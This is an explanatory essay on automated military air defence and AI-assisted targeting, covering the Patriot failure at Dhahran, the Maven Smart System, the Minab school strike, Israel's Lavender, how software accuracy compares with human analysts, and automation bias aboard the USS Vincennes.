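Missiles later made the case for automation much stronger. If a ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away flying at 700 m/s, the missile will arrive in about 29 seconds. If the crew wants to destroy it at least 5 km from the ship, they have even less time to decide. The missile reaches the 5 km mark after about 21 seconds, and their interceptor takes seven seconds to fly that far, so they have about 14 seconds to identify the missile, decide and fire. If they first detect it at 10 km, they have almost no time. An attacker can also send several missiles at once.

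The American Phalanx, a rapid-firing 20 mm gun, is a ship's last line of defence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it operates without help from the ship's other systems to engage missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft that have got past the outer defences. In automatic operation, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. This covers nearly the whole targeting cycle, but people decide beforehand what sort of object it should attack and when to switch it on.

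Aegis, which coordinates a warship's radars and longer-range missiles, lets the crew choose how much to automate. In automatic mode, it can fire at objects that meet criteria the captain approved in advance, such as speed, height and heading, unless somebody stops it. In other modes, the crew order each engagement.

Patriot, the army's land-based air-defence missile system, also has manual and automatic modes. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the U.S. Congress's auditors, explains that operators use the software to specify a type of target, such as a ballistic missile. The computer then looks for radar returns that fit this profile.

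### Why these defences met little objection

Automatic defences have attracted much less opposition than weapons that search for people or vehicles. When these defences work as intended against a missile, they destroy a machine with nobody aboard. They protect a limited area around a ship or base for a limited time, and a person can usually switch them off. Waiting for a human decision may also get the crew killed. These are good reasons to object less to them, but each depends on conditions that don't always hold.

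First, the targets can have people aboard. The U.S. Navy lists high-speed aircraft among Phalanx's targets, and the current version can also engage helicopters and small, fast boats. Attacking a crewed boat raises questions about who is aboard and what they intend. A boat heading fast towards a warship may be attacking it, or its driver may be lost or careless.

A boundary is useful only if the defenders can control which aircraft cross it. The V-1 gun belt extended 10,000 yards out to sea and 5,000 yards inland. Hill's headquarters ordered fighters to stay above 5,000 feet over the belt and other aircraft above 10,000, so almost anything below 5,000 feet was a V-1. A warship near a civilian air route cannot restrict traffic this way. A crew using Aegis has shot down an airliner, and crews using Patriot have shot down friendly aircraft.

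Supervision is the weakest of the three assurances when time is short. A supervisor with 14 seconds can stop an attack if a warning light comes on or the object is plainly in the wrong place, but can hardly investigate an ambiguous radar track. Supervisors also often rely on the same sensors and software as the machine. And being able to stop a launch doesn't help when the system fails to fire at a real missile.

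### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot unit covering the area, Alpha Battery, never fired at it. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) traced the failure to a tiny error in how the computer handled time.

Patriot's radar first searched widely for an object that behaved like a Scud. The computer then used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The radar processed signals only from a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud; otherwise, the system did not track or engage it.

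The clock counted time in tenths of a second. To predict a position, the computer had to convert the count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth is an endless fraction in binary, as one third is in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The errors that GAO lists match a stored value of 838,860/8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046, which is too small by roughly 0.000000095.

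Over 100 hours, the clock counted 3.6 million tenths of a second. An error of 0.0000000954 seconds in each adds up to 0.343 seconds. The report puts the resulting displacement of the range gate at 687 m, which implies a target speed of about 2,000 m/s. At the speed given elsewhere in the report, 3,750 miles an hour, the displacement would be about 575 m. Both distances are far greater than the 137 m at which the system would lose the target.

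The prediction depends on the short interval between two detections, so a slightly slow clock would have mattered little if both times carried nearly the same error. Subtracting one from the other would have canceled most of it. The displacement GAO reported is what would result if only one of the two times carried the full error. GAO does not explain this step, but it does say that the displacement grew in proportion to both the target's speed and the time the system had been running.

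The radar could detect a real Scud, but because of the calculation error, the computer checked for it in the wrong place and never confirmed what it was. The error was easy to miss in a short test. Engineers had designed Patriot to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and to run for only a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia, crews kept it in one place for days and used it against much faster targets.

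Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, the army had received Israeli data showing that Patriot's range gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of operation. The shift grew steadily, so it would reach 50 percent, the point at which tracking failed, after about 20 hours. Army officials did not work out that limit, and they assumed that other crews were not running Patriot for so long. The Israelis had collected the data with external recorders, which American commanders had decided not to use for fear that the recorders might shut the system down.

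Programmers released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran only on the 26th, the day after the attack. Army documents cited in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) put its arrival in Saudi Arabia on the 24th, so it may have been in the country before the Scud struck. Crews could have fixed the problem temporarily by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. On 21 February the army warned them that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. When the Scud arrived, Alpha Battery's computer had been running for more than three days past the limit.

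## How does software help armies choose targets today?

Software helps armies choose targets by combining intelligence from many sources, marking possible targets and proposing ways to strike them. The software has clearly made this work faster, but it is much harder to tell whether it has improved the choices, because armies publish little about their mistakes.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

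The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the U.S. Department of Defense. It came out of Project Maven, which the department started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs how the system works from public demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

The software first merges data. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 sources into its version. Sources useful for targeting include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents, many of them in incompatible formats. Analysts used to consult several separate systems, and sometimes printouts from different terminals, but Maven puts everything on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that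 people once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that only collected the data, without any artificial intelligence, would let the same staff do up to 33 times as much analysis.

The next step is classification. Computer-vision models trained on example images search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a possible target. Human analysts then check the labels. They could not search all the imagery themselves. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review the company's pictures from a single day. The labels are less reliable in some conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and worked with its developers to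 improve it.

Staff then have to narrow the marked objects down to lawful targets and prioritise them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritised targets in the war against Iran. CSIS describes how the software ranks the available means of attack, but not how it would rank targets.

Once a user selects a target, Maven lists the forces that could strike it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that it also proposes munitions and directions of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A person then approves the strike, orders it through the same interface and watches the result. Stanley said the process had previously required eight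 or nine systems, and people had moved information between them by hand.

Maven also includes a large language model, software that works with ordinary written language. The model has been Claude, made by Anthropic, which later had a dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses. An analyst can ask it questions about the battlefield or have it look for patterns among thousands of detections. This adds a different risk of error, because a well-written summary of false information is harder to reject than a yellow box around a cow. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures.

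### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and a targeting cell of about 20 people to match the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell handled targets that crews had to strike quickly, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history.

The corps achieved this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The exercises tested the real process from finding a target to firing at it, but nobody was trying to kill the staff or jam their communications, and no civilians lived near the targets. Probasco studied how the army developed the software, mainly by interviewing people involved, and chose not to publish operational details. The comparison therefore lacks a definition of "performance",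 which readers would need to check it.

The headcounts may not cover the same work either. Some of the 2,000 people in 2003 did jobs that software now does, but others may have done jobs that analysts, contractors or satellite operators outside the 20-person cell do today. But the difference is a hundredfold, so a large saving in labour seems very likely even after such adjustments.

Estimates of how much software speeds up targeting vary. Kahn and colleagues say that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. An unnamed intelligence official, whom CSIS quotes from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. These figures probably measure different parts of the process, so they should not be averaged or multiplied.

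Army leaders hope to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an article calling for binding rules, describes the goal as 1,000 strikes an hour. In Probasco's account, the decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them, so there would be fewer than 1,000 strikes an hour. If 20 people shared the work equally and one person made each decision, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

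### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The figure of 1,000 is best read as a claim by US Central Command, which ran the campaign, because no outsider could have counted the targets.

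It is difficult to say how much of the increase came from the software, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready, and a planned first day can draw on work done years earlier. Former military officials told the journalist Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that Central Command maintains a target list compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. If so, Maven may have helped staff organise and carry out many attacks on sites that people had chosen long before. However, The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The claims that Maven suggested targets and that it helped staff strike them are easy to confuse because the number is the same, but staff may have used Maven to strike targets it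 did not suggest.

The later pace may be better evidence, since the easiest prepared targets would have been struck first. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The article assumes that Maven was central to this, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process huge amounts of information and that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

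### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. This is the best-supported minimum for the death toll. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths, a figure that still appears widely, but in April the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156, including a six-month-old fetus.

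The American government has not published a finding. In March an unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". On 22 November the cause was still undisclosed, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on The Atlantic.

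In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and failed to update or verify its intelligence. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

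If the missiles went where planners sent them, the failure was in identifying the building. It had once been part of the military compound, and the main American database still listed it as military after it got its own walls and entrance and a playground. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, and The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, both give this account.

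The public evidence does not show that AI chose the school. Albergotti's sources blamed people for failing to notice changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school. They said the compound was probably on the old target list and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. A reviewer who saw something odd could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. An internet search could also have revealed the school.

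In September Bloomberg reported that AI had played a larger part. According to the Hindustan Times' account of the story, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with faulty intelligence and old imagery. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also mentioned cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

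These two accounts can both be true. People could have put the wrong entry in the database, and other people could then have failed to check it because the software gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues call this kind of mistake an error of omission, in which users fail to act because an automated system issued no alert. It could have happened without any malfunction, and even if the software had no function for spotting old records. After the attack came to light, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence, which suggests that the earlier version had no such tools or inadequate ones.

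This is the most plausible reading, but it depends on unnamed officials describing an unpublished investigation. If it is right, Minab is also a poor argument for removing AI from targeting, because software that compared recent images with old ones might have caught the mistake. Central Command seems to have drawn that lesson. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. But a person gave the 2019 warning, and it went unused because nobody had connected two databases.

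### Gospel, Lavender and Delta

Israel used two decision-support systems in Gaza before the war with Iran. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Lavender uses information about people to indicate who may belong to an armed group, something a camera cannot show.

The first detailed press account of Lavender, published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a manual check of a sample had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. Officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

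If the sample was representative, an error rate of 10 percent would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not the number of people wrongly killed. The error rate also depends on how the checkers decided who was a militant, and they may have used some of the same intelligence as the software. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

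The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of this dispute may be about words. A database that only stores reports about a person differs from software that combines them into a rating, but staff could use either to draw up a list of people to attack.

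The claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike is now in doubt. Kahn and colleagues, citing 2024 reporting by Dwoskin, consider it likely incorrect. They attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Their discussion is a brief footnote in a paper about something else, so it hardly settles the matter. In April 2026, Hehir still presented the claim as established fact.

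If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders bear more of the responsibility, but the people on the list are no safer. When software rates how likely someone is to be a militant, somebody must decide how high the rating has to be before an attack is possible. Lowering that threshold produces more targets and, other things equal, a larger share of mistakes. If the rules allowed attacks on weak evidence, an officer could spend an hour on each name and still approve many wrong ones.

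Ukraine's Delta serves a more familiar military purpose. Kahn and colleagues group it with GisArta and Kropyva, also Ukrainian, as systems that combine battlefield sensor data, let users search it and offer recommendations. An armoured vehicle near the front is easier to identify as a target than a suspected militant in a city, so success with Delta would be little evidence that Lavender works.

### Faster, but more precise?

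The exercises, Stanley's account of the old systems and the pace of strikes on Iran all suggest that software speeds up targeting. Interested parties supplied much of this evidence, but the basic claim is not in serious doubt. Hehir notes that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days against Iran, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. Some of that difference reflects the kind of war.

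The evidence for precision is much weaker. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. Probasco says that the manual process it replaces leaves many opportunities for error, which is reasonable, since people copying coordinates between eight systems will sometimes copy them wrongly. Software can prevent those mistakes but still pass along a wrong database entry, as apparently happened at Minab.

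To show that software had made targeting more precise, an army would need to report how often its staff had correctly identified what they struck, with and without the software, for similar targets. It would also need to count the civilians harmed. Tests of how well software recognises objects would help, but they measure only part of targeting precision. According to 72news.ru, the Pentagon has mostly published totals instead, such as 13,000 targets struck in the first weeks of the war with Iran.

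Speed also makes precision more important. If staff misidentify one target in every hundred, raising the pace from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 raises the number of wrong targets attacked from one a day to ten. The software would have to cut the error rate to one in a thousand to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. If the faster campaign ended sooner and struck the same number of targets overall, the total number of mistakes would not rise, but faster targeting also makes it easier to strike more targets.

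### Why outsiders rarely learn whether AI contributed

Investigators at a bomb site can often identify the weapon from its fragments, but not why somebody chose that building. For that they would need the target database, records of what appeared on people's screens and interviews with the staff, and the military controls access to all of these. Secrecy is partly justified, since an enemy who knew exactly how Maven recognises targets could learn to hide from it.

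Even the military may not know whether AI helped choose a target. Hehir recounts that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it answered that it could not determine whether AI had been used. That answer may have been evasive, but it could also be true. Choosing a single target may involve an image label, a language model's summary, a decades-old list and several human reviewers. Unless the system records what each person saw and when, nobody can later say which of these was decisive. A missing warning is even harder to trace, because an investigator has to think to ask what the software should have flagged.

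Outsiders also depend on the military to release what it finds. A U.S. official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, but more than 120 days later it had published no findings. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also stopped support for congressional visits to the region that he had not personally approved, and the Pentagon refused Senator Chris Murphy a visit to the base in Qatar that houses Central Command's headquarters there.

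By October, officials were saying the Minab investigation had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, but the Pentagon still described it as ongoing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days would start only when the Pentagon declared the investigation finished.

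## Does software identify targets more accurately than people?

In the best-known comparison, from 2024, people recognised military objects more accurately than software did. In civilian tests since then, the result has depended on the task. The most important distinction, between fighters and civilians, is hard to test because the parties often disagree, even afterwards, about who was a fighter.

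The case for software is still serious. A classifier does not tire, panic or want revenge, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has based a moral argument for armed robots on this. It can also examine far more data than a person can. The journalist Katrina Manson, in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, gives an example from before Project Maven in which five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes labelling such footage as tedious and says it can lead to burnout and mistakes from fatigue. Manson says that when the American military tried Maven in Afghanistan, the software began to detect people whom human screeners had not seen. A fair test would therefore compare software with the analysts armies actually have, late in a long shift, rather than with a rested expert studying one clear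 picture.

### How often people get it wrong

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a U.S. Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and hit two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

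Exhaustion may have played a part, but all of Ramos's evidence agreed, and software working from the same intercepts and reports would probably have reached the same conclusion. He thinks a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but it would have needed information that contradicted the rest, such as the exact positions of his own men. He still opposes letting a machine decide in close combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

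Other mistakes have killed many more people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that an American strike in Somalia killed up to 22 friendly troops in September 2016, before Maven existed. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports an investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations that killed or wounded at least 3,336 civilians between 2007 and May 2025. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, said that failures to identify civilians contributed to many of the deaths. Many happened at night or around dawn, when a suspect may be easier to find at home but his family is likely to be there too.

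These figures show that the human record is bad, but they do not give a human error rate. The investigators used Airwars's records of civilian harm, so the 884 operations are probably not typical of all strikes. Planners may have known about and accepted the presence of some of the civilians who died. Maven may also have helped with some of the strikes after 2017.

### Maven against the analysts

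The 2024 comparison comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, according to Air Force Times. The Kyiv Independent reports that the object was a tank and that the test used various types of imagery. On these figures, the software made about two and a half times as many mistakes as the analysts.

In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to about 30 percent. Comparing that figure with the analysts' overall score of 84 percent would be unfair, since snow presumably hides tanks from people too. A single percentage also does not distinguish missing a tank from mistaking a lorry for one. Air Force Times does not say who established what each picture really showed, or how. If other analysts did, the test partly measured how far analysts agree with one another, which would favour the people.

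Maven's accuracy depended heavily on its training data. When an American targeting cell began helping Ukraine in February 2022, Manson says, the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight on pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv, after which the software started to find things. So Maven's 60 percent score was not a fixed limit, and the system may be much more accurate today. Manson argues that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't.

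These percentages mean little out of context. Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One, reports that Maven was about 80 percent accurate after its first week of combat trials, which began in December 2017. Maven probably did not get worse between then and 2024. Its early version labelled people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, which may well be easier than picking out a tank in a satellite image.

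Software on board weapons has been less successful at recognising targets. Manson reports that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the Pentagon has been developing, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She partly blames late software, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the algorithms to many kinds of drone, so the poor results don't only reflect the algorithms' accuracy.

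### Newer tests, mostly on civilian images

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested an off-the-shelf image model on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of Ukraine. The researchers compared its answers with labels that people had assigned by hand, such as "military truck" or "self-propelled artillery". The model was right 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third, a variation the researchers linked to video quality. Each picture was already cropped to a vehicle, so the model did not have to find it first. The researchers wanted to study a classifier's mistakes, not to build the best classifier, and they did not give people the same test.

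Mots'oehli and Babeli (2026), in *Front-to-Back*, compared people and software directly, though on ordinary traffic in South Africa. The task was to match a vehicle in a picture from a car's front camera with the same vehicle in a later picture from the rear camera, choosing among at least three candidates. The researchers had checked all 500 matches by hand. On close-up pictures of the vehicle, 25 people chose correctly 92.2 percent of the time, and the best of seven AI models 76.6 percent. When the whole front-camera image was visible, the people's score rose to 94 percent, while the models generally did worse than with the close-ups. This weakness could matter in war, where the surroundings may reveal what a building is for. But nobody had trained these models for the task, and a specialised system might do better.

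Software is clearly better than people at comparing faces. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) measures performance as the probability of rating a matching pair of faces as more alike than a non-matching pair, so guessing scores 0.5. People working alone averaged 0.796, and the machine scored 0.958. Combining the machine's judgment with every person's gave an average of 0.944, slightly worse than the machine alone. A selective rule that took account of how good each person was raised the average to 0.975. Professional experience doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022) reviews research in which passport officers and students had similar error rates.

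The answer can also depend on which people are tested. In an experiment on searching images for a target, *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) found that only the more sensitive observers outperformed the software. The less sensitive observers did worse than the software alone, even with its help.

*Overhead MNIST* (2021) compared software with a single volunteer at labelling small pictures taken from above. The software labelled 96.4 percent correctly and the volunteer 93.86 percent, with most trouble over parking lots and helicopters. The paper also raises the question of how software could exceed human performance when people wrote the labels. Software can beat one volunteer by agreeing more often with the people who labelled the pictures, but if they mistook a decoy for a helicopter, the software would be marked correct for making the same mistake. To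 show that software can detect something people cannot, testers need better evidence than the picture itself, such as a record of what was parked there.

### Why most of the people flagged may be civilians

Even an accurate classifier can flag more civilians than fighters if fighters are rare. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people in a town are fighters, and that a classifier correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilians. It flags 90 fighters and 495 civilians, so only about 15 percent of the people on its list are fighters.

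In general, the share of flagged people who are fighters is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters the classifier catches, and f the share of civilians it wrongly flags. If half the 10,000 people were fighters, the same classifier would flag 4,500 fighters and 250 civilians, and its list would be 95 percent correct. A score from a test with equal numbers of fighters and civilians would therefore be a very misleading guide to its accuracy in the town. This effect also helps explain why American planners, as Manson reports, expect to accept more recognition errors in a naval war once civilian ships have had time to leave.

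Overall accuracy hides how many of the people flagged are civilians. In the town, the classifier labels 95 percent of the 10,000 people correctly, but software that flagged nobody would be right for 99 percent. If the classifier still caught 90 fighters, it could flag only ten civilians, or about 0.1 percent of them, for nine in ten people on the list to be fighters. That is one-fiftieth as many civilians as it flags now. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls Lavender's reported 10 percent error rate a "false positive rate", but that figure was a share of the people marked. The comparable figure for the town is the 85 percent of flagged people who are civilians, not the 5 percent of civilians who are flagged.

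A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 fighters and about 25 civilians on the list, so roughly three-quarters of those listed would be fighters. But these figures hold only if the second check uses independent evidence. If both checks rely on the same phone records, for example, they will tend to misidentify the same civilians.

The arithmetic applies equally to human analysts. But analysts cannot examine 10,000 people one by one, so they usually start with people already under suspicion, among whom fighters are more common. Software can screen the whole town. This ability to examine more data is one of the best arguments for using software, but it can also produce long lists made up mostly of civilians.

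### Why test scores may not carry over to war

Some tests are much narrower than their names suggest. MSTAR is a set of radar images that researchers use to test the recognition of military vehicles. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a version with 299 training images and 274 test images of a T-72 tank. All show the same tank, serial number A64, with the radar at an angle of 17 degrees in training and 15 degrees in the test. A high score is good evidence that software can recognise that tank again from nearly the same angle, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a different T-72 with a damaged turret and branches tied to its hull.

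A larger change of angle contributed to the failure of an experimental U.S. Air Force program that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for one missile at a slant. When it then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was only about 25 percent, yet it rated its confidence at 90 percent. High confidence ratings would have given an operator little protection against mistakes. More varied training images would help, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly generate artificial images, but how realistic these can be depends on how much the developers know about the actual missiles.

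Testers can simulate some difficult conditions. Alblas and colleagues added artificial snow, rain, motion blur and blacked-out strips to pictures. But they point out that nobody can test every possible input to a vision system, because the number is practically unlimited. An enemy will also look for the conditions that the testers left out. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. He gave no comparable figure for people, but he knows the product and has a commercial reason to give a higher number.

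In one of the best-known demonstrations of target recognition, the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in late 2020, the algorithm identified an inflatable tank in the open, according to C4ISRNET. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a decommissioned tank in the summer of 2020, and the two accounts may concern different trials. Using an inflatable tank is a sensible way to test whether data can pass from a satellite image to a missile crew. But identifying the decoy counted as a success in the exercise, and in war it would be a mistake, because the enemy inflates such tanks to draw fire.

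Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, by the researcher Ayeza Areej, explains that certification covers a system under particular conditions at a particular time. If the software keeps learning after its release, the original test no longer describes it. An enemy could also use camouflage and deception to distort what it learns. Areej does not claim that this has happened with the AI-guided drones used so far in Ukraine. But overnight retraining like Maven's in 2022 raises a milder version of the problem, because the new algorithm may be better at finding tanks in snow but worse at something nobody had time to check.

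### Who counts as a fighter

On the night in 2019 when American special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book for Maven's role, reports that the strike killed two men and that a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

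If Barakat is right, the software did better than people at finding the vehicle, and his friends died as a result. A camera could show a vehicle driving near the raid, but not whether the men in it were a threat, because that depended on why they were driving there.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. The investigation's headline links the introduction of AI to an increase in civilian harm, but that link does not establish that the software caused the increase. In March 2017, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes by designating parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that reported strikes rose dramatically afterwards. These changes could have led to more civilian deaths even without Maven.

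Experts told The Intercept (2020) that under the looser rules the military might also count more of the civilians it killed as combatants. According to The Intercept (2019), U.S. Africa Command said that 110 strikes had killed 800 "terrorists" and denied any civilian deaths, which an Amnesty official called "just not plausible". Al Jazeera (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the command has since acknowledged killing six Somali civilians, while Airwars estimates up to 170. A classifier that flagged all 800 people would be rated perfect using the command's 2019 count but could be rated poor using Airwars's estimate.

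On the available evidence, software is better than most people at comparing faces, and it can search far more footage and sometimes find things they miss. People did better in the only direct comparison on recognising military vehicles, but that comparison is old, and a new one might come out differently. There is no comparable evidence that software is better at telling fighters from civilians. An army could produce such evidence only by letting people outside its chain of command establish who was killed.

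## Do people still decide when a machine makes the recommendation?

A person who approves a machine's recommendation makes a real decision only if they would have refused a bad one. Military crews have sometimes accepted bad recommendations, and so have volunteers in experiments. People seem to do better when they know the task and can check the advice against other information.

People can follow a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it to be wrong (automation bias) or reject its advice when it is right (algorithm aversion). Reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An officer who approves them all approves all 50 wrong ones. An officer who distrusts the software and rejects a fifth at random approves 40 wrong ones on average, but also rejects 190 sound ones. That may still be worth it if the wrong recommendations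 would kill civilians and a missed target can wait. But an officer who can tell good recommendations from bad ones would do far better.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people aboard, over the Persian Gulf. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) drew on recordings from the ship's Aegis system, which showed the plane climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. But the crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

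The crew's first mistake was misidentifying the airliner. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and an operator on the Vincennes received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner never sent it. The operator had selected the plane on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft, but the area his equipment was querying did not move with the plane. For almost 90 seconds the equipment was still querying the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground may well have sent the code.

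The second mistake was about altitude. Another operator called out that the plane was descending, although his console showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Captain Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than four minutes between learning of the plane and deciding to fire.

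Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator, once convinced he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that he had confused the plane's altitude with its range, which really was falling.

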